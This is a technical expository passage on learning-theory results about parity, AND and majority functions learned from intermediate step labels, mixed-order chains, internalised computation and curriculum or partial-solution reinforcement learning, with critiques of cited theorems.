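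For the AND, the bits take the values 0 and 1, and the intermediate labels are the ANDs of $k/2$ pairs that together make up the hidden set. The product of an intermediate label and a bit averages 1/4 if the bit belongs to the pair and 1/8 if it doesn't, so the learner can identify every pair from simple averages. With 50 hidden bits out of 100, there are 25 intermediate labels, and the learner needs only 2,500 averages to find the whole set. The theorem is about finding the hidden bits. The head outputs the average of two bits, so computing their AND takes a further operation.

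Their lower bound for training without these labels has a different cause from the one for parity. An AND of 50 random bits equals 1 with probability $2^{-50}$, or about $10^{-15}$, so even a billion examples will almost certainly all be labeled 0. No algorithm can find the hidden set from such data, however long it runs. But a learner that always predicts 0 is almost never wrong, so the function is trivial to learn in the PAC sense.

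The problem becomes easy once the data contain a few examples with the label 1. Any bit that is 0 in such an example must be irrelevant, and 13 such examples rule out all 50 irrelevant bits with more than 99% probability. Learning is therefore limited by a shortage of informative examples rather than of computing time, although Hu and colleagues describe the problem as solvable with enough data but computationally intractable.

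The theorem also contains an error. Its lower bound is on the smallest error over all positions, but a learner that calls every position irrelevant makes no error on the irrelevant ones. The proof supports the bound only for each position separately, averaged over the possible hidden sets.

For majority, Hu and colleagues prove only that intermediate labels help. For training without such labels, they cite a lower bound by Bo Chen and others (2025). That bound can hold at most for particular networks or training procedures, not for all gradient-based learners, because each relevant bit of a majority is correlated with the final label. When the label is the majority of 51 relevant bits out of 100, about 6,300 examples are enough to find all 51 from single-bit averages, which one gradient step on a linear model computes.

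Hu and colleagues describe the counting argument behind such bounds. For a parity and a typical input, almost exactly half of all candidate sets give each label, so the label gives little information about which set is correct. A majority label is more informative. If 55 of the 100 bits are 1, for example, about 85% of all sets of 51 positions contain a majority of 1s.

### Chains in different orders

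A parity doesn't depend on the order of its bits, so two people could multiply the same hidden set of bits in different orders and write down different running products. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (Joshi, Magen and colleagues, 2026) studies learning from training data that mix these orders.

If every example uses the same order, each ratio of consecutive labels is the same hidden bit in every example, and about $\log n$ examples are enough to find all the positions. In a mixture of orders, the third ratio might be $x_4$ in one example and $x_{17}$ in the next. But the sum of all the ratios is the sum of the hidden bits in any order. In the six-bit example above, this sum is −1 − 1 + 1 − 1 = −2.

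The product of this sum and $x_j$ averages 1 if $j$ is in $S$ and 0 otherwise. On a single example the product typically has size $\sqrt k$, so the learner needs on the order of $k\log n$ examples to detect the difference. This works even if an adversary chooses the order for each example after seeing the inputs. It also works when each step contains an error with some fixed probability below one half and the error carries over into later steps.

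When the order is random, the labels reveal only how many of the hidden bits are −1. Each example therefore gives at most $\log_2(k+1)$ bits of information, so any learner needs at least about $k\log(n/k)/\log k$ examples. Mixing orders makes the data less informative, but an efficient learner still exists.

In experiments with 100 input bits, a four-layer transformer reached 100% accuracy on parities of 50, 75 and 90 bits, whether the data used a fixed order or mixed orders. Mixed orders took more training. The number of examples needed grew almost linearly with $k$ for mixed orders but hardly grew for a fixed order. Wen and colleagues had found roughly linear growth for a fixed order too, but they used a one-layer transformer and a stricter standard of success.

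### Computing the parity without writing the steps

A transformer trained on running products normally has to write them out before it can give the answer. Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026) proved in *Learning through Internalization* that a simplified transformer can learn to answer without writing them out.

The network has one layer of linear attention and a fixed zigzag function that outputs 0 for even numbers and 1 for odd ones. Training only has to find attention weights that are 1 on each hidden position and 0 elsewhere. With these weights, and with bits written as 0 and 1, the network computes the parity in a single pass.

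It does so in $k$ phases. For four hidden bits they work as follows:

1. Train on all the running parities. At the end of the input, where the chain begins, the network learns to output the first hidden bit.
2. Remove the first running parity, so that the network must now output the parity of two bits at that point. Its current answer is wrong exactly when the second hidden bit is 1, so training adds that bit.
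3. Remove the next one. The network adds the third hidden bit in the same way.
4. Remove the next one again, leaving only the final label. After this phase the network computes the whole parity at once.

The final network is correct on every input, and the total running time is polynomial. Each phase uses a fresh batch of on the order of $n^3$ examples, up to a logarithmic factor, and on the order of $n$ gradient steps. The last phase uses ordinary parity examples, but by then the network has learned all but one of the hidden bits.

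Tsilivis and colleagues also tested a standard two-layer ReLU network on a noisy parity of 12 bits out of 25. They supplied the running parities as extra inputs and then replaced them with zeros one by one. The network learned to predict the label from the 25 bits alone, while direct training failed. Training on a mixture of all the stages also worked, so their order wasn't essential. Noise affected 10% of the final labels but none of the 11 extra inputs, so those inputs revealed all but one of the hidden positions exactly. The problem also has only 5.2 million candidate sets, which is small enough for exhaustive search.

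Internalisation was less reliable when the network also had to learn the arithmetic. Tsilivis and colleagues trained transformers to add up to 25 numbers modulo $q$, which for $q=2$ is the parity of all the bits. The transformers failed to learn from final answers alone but succeeded when trained on every intermediate total. Gradually removing the totals often produced a network that gave the right answer in one pass, sometimes with only one layer. But many of these networks did worse on inputs whose sums followed a different distribution, whereas networks that wrote out the totals lost little or no accuracy. The one-pass networks had probably learned shortcuts that suited the training inputs.

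### Easier examples and partly revealed solutions

A curriculum can also help without showing the learner any intermediate steps. Tsilivis and colleagues cite two results from 2023, one by Abbe and others and one by Cornacchia and Mossel, in which a two-layer network learns a hidden parity from a carefully chosen sequence of input distributions. For example, the first inputs might contain biased bits, so single-bit averages reveal the relevant positions. The learner then only has to fit a function of $k$ known bits on uniform inputs.

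In reinforcement learning, a model generates its own solutions and receives a reward for correct ones. If a solution has many steps, guessing will almost never earn the reward. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* describes a method that reveals the beginning of a correct solution and trains the model to complete it. The method shortens the revealed part separately for each training example as the model improves.

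One test was a chain of parities on 16 input bits. For each input bit, the model writes a pair of bits. The first can be anything, and the second must be the parity of that free bit, the input bit and the previous pair's parity bit. A model that guesses gets all 16 pairs right about once in 65,000 tries, but it succeeds half the time if it is given the first 15 pairs.

A language model with about a billion parameters learned the task from 1,024 training examples in fewer than 700 iterations. Supervised training followed by ordinary reinforcement learning taught it only the format of the answers. The free bits also help the model learn the rule, because it can try both values of the free bit after the same beginning and see that the correct parity changes. This resembles flipping a single bit with a value query.

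*Provable Sample Efficiency of Curriculum Post-Training for Transformer Reasoning* (Bu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analyses why such curricula can reduce exponential complexity to polynomial. A model that picks four positions at random from 100, one after another, finds a particular sequence about once in $10^8$ tries. If it can first practise on the parity of the first bit in the sequence, then the first two bits, and so on, each stage adds one unknown position and takes about 100 tries, or about 400 in all.

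The analysis by Bu and colleagues assumes that the model already gives every permissible next step a similar probability. If the model almost never samples the right step, even a single stage can take a very long time. The curriculum also needs a way to check answers to the shorter problems, and final labels for the full parity don't provide one.

### Who supplies the steps?

These results are consistent with the lower bounds for parity because the learner receives different information. The statistical query bound applies when every label is the product of all $k$ hidden bits and the inputs are uniformly random. Running products add labels that depend on fewer hidden bits, and biased inputs make single bits informative about the label.

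A teacher must know the hidden set to write down its running products, so a learner with only the final labels can't generate them itself. This isn't an obstacle for ordinary arithmetic, because people know the procedure and can write out as many worked solutions as they like. When nobody knows the procedure, the learner still has to solve the original search problem.

Joshi and colleagues proved that even correct intermediate steps can be useless for learning functions that apply the same weighted threshold repeatedly, appending each result to the input. These functions are easy to learn from the steps of a single source. But two sources can compute the same function, one giving uninformative steps whenever the final answer is 0 and the other whenever it is 1. If the first source supplies exactly the examples with answer 0 and the second supplies the rest, the learner could reconstruct all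 the steps from the final answers. Learning is then as hard as it is without the steps, and under standard cryptographic assumptions no polynomial-time algorithm can do even slightly better than guessing.
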